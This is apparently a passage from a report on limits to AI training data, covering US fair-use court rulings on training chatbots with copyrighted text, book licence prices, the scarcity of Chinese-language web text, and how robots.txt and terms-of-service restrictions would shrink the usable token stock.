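No American court has settled whether developers may train chatbots on copyrighted text without permission. The cases depend on fair use, an exception to copyright that courts decide mainly by considering whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists the decisions up to 5 November 2026.

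In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use to train a language model on books and to scan printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he did not excuse the company for building a library of pirated books. It had downloaded at least 7 million copies, according to the ruling as quoted in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025). Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers only conduct up to August 2025 and leaves open whether a model's output can infringe copyright. Because the case settled, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

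Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but on much narrower grounds. The 13 authors who sued hadn't provided meaningful evidence that AI-generated books would flood the market and reduce their sales. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, so authors with better evidence could win a similar case.

The first appeals court decision went the other way in September 2026, when the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI because the tool found passages in existing court decisions and couldn't write new text. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* adds that ROSS could have used the freely available court decisions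 but chose the summaries because that was easier.

The most important disagreement is over licence fees. The Third Circuit counted the loss of a developing market for training licences as harm to the copyright owner. According to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), both California judges rejected this kind of argument. Chhabria considered it circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a New York court to rule that its training was fair use, and that case is still pending.

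The outcome could greatly change the price of text. TMTPost quotes a publishing executive who said AI companies were offering about $10 a book for a permanent licence, which he considered far too little. At that price, a trillion tokens of books would cost $80 million. At the $3,000 a book that Anthropic paid to settle, they would cost $24 billion. The settlement was compensation for piracy, not a market price, but the difference suggests that a court ruling could make the same text affordable or uneconomic, much as a change in tax or price can move oil in or out of reserves.

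### Chinese-language text

The limit also depends on which language a developer needs. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with about 49% for English. Applying those shares to Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens gives:

Chinese: 300 × 0.013 = 3.9 trillion tokens

English: 300 × 0.49 = 147 trillion tokens

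The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost four times the total for Chinese web text. A developer that used only Chinese web text would already have run out. Chinese developers also train on English and other languages, so the shortage limits what their models can learn about China more than it limits the size of their datasets.

The 3.9 trillion figure is probably too low for all Chinese writing. The 1.3% share comes from a survey of websites, but a lot of Chinese text is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't give outside developers access to it. Better access could matter more for Chinese than for English. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, but the plan concentrates on fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare. Meanwhile, some Chinese publishers have begun to prohibit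 AI training on their work.

### One stock under two rules

If developers can use anything on the indexed web, the usable stock is the middle estimate calculated earlier, 326 trillion tokens before rounding (20% of the 510 trillion on the indexed web, multiplied by 3.2 for repetition). If they must obey both robots.txt and terms of service, the stock halves to 163 trillion.

| Rule | Text removed | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Effect on the projected date |
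|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None | 326 | – |
| Obey robots.txt only | 8% | 300 | 5 weeks earlier |
| Restrictive | 50% | 163 | 10 months earlier |

The calculation assumes that restrictions are as common across the whole web as in the datasets researchers studied, and that developers delete old copies of restricted pages. It also assumes that sites with a restrictive robots.txt file have restrictive terms too. If the two groups didn't overlap at all, developers would lose 58% of the text and the date would be a year earlier. The biggest uncertainty is the 50% figure. At the top of the error range for RefinedWeb, terms of service would remove 83% of the text and make the date two years earlier.

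Restricted text is probably also better than average, since so much of it comes from news sites and other large publishers. Losing it could therefore reduce the stock's quality more than its token count.

Even the restrictive rule lets developers use any page whose owner hasn't objected. If courts decided that developers needed permission for every copyrighted page, an owner's silence would count as a refusal, and the usable stock would depend mostly on how many owners were willing to sell and at what price.
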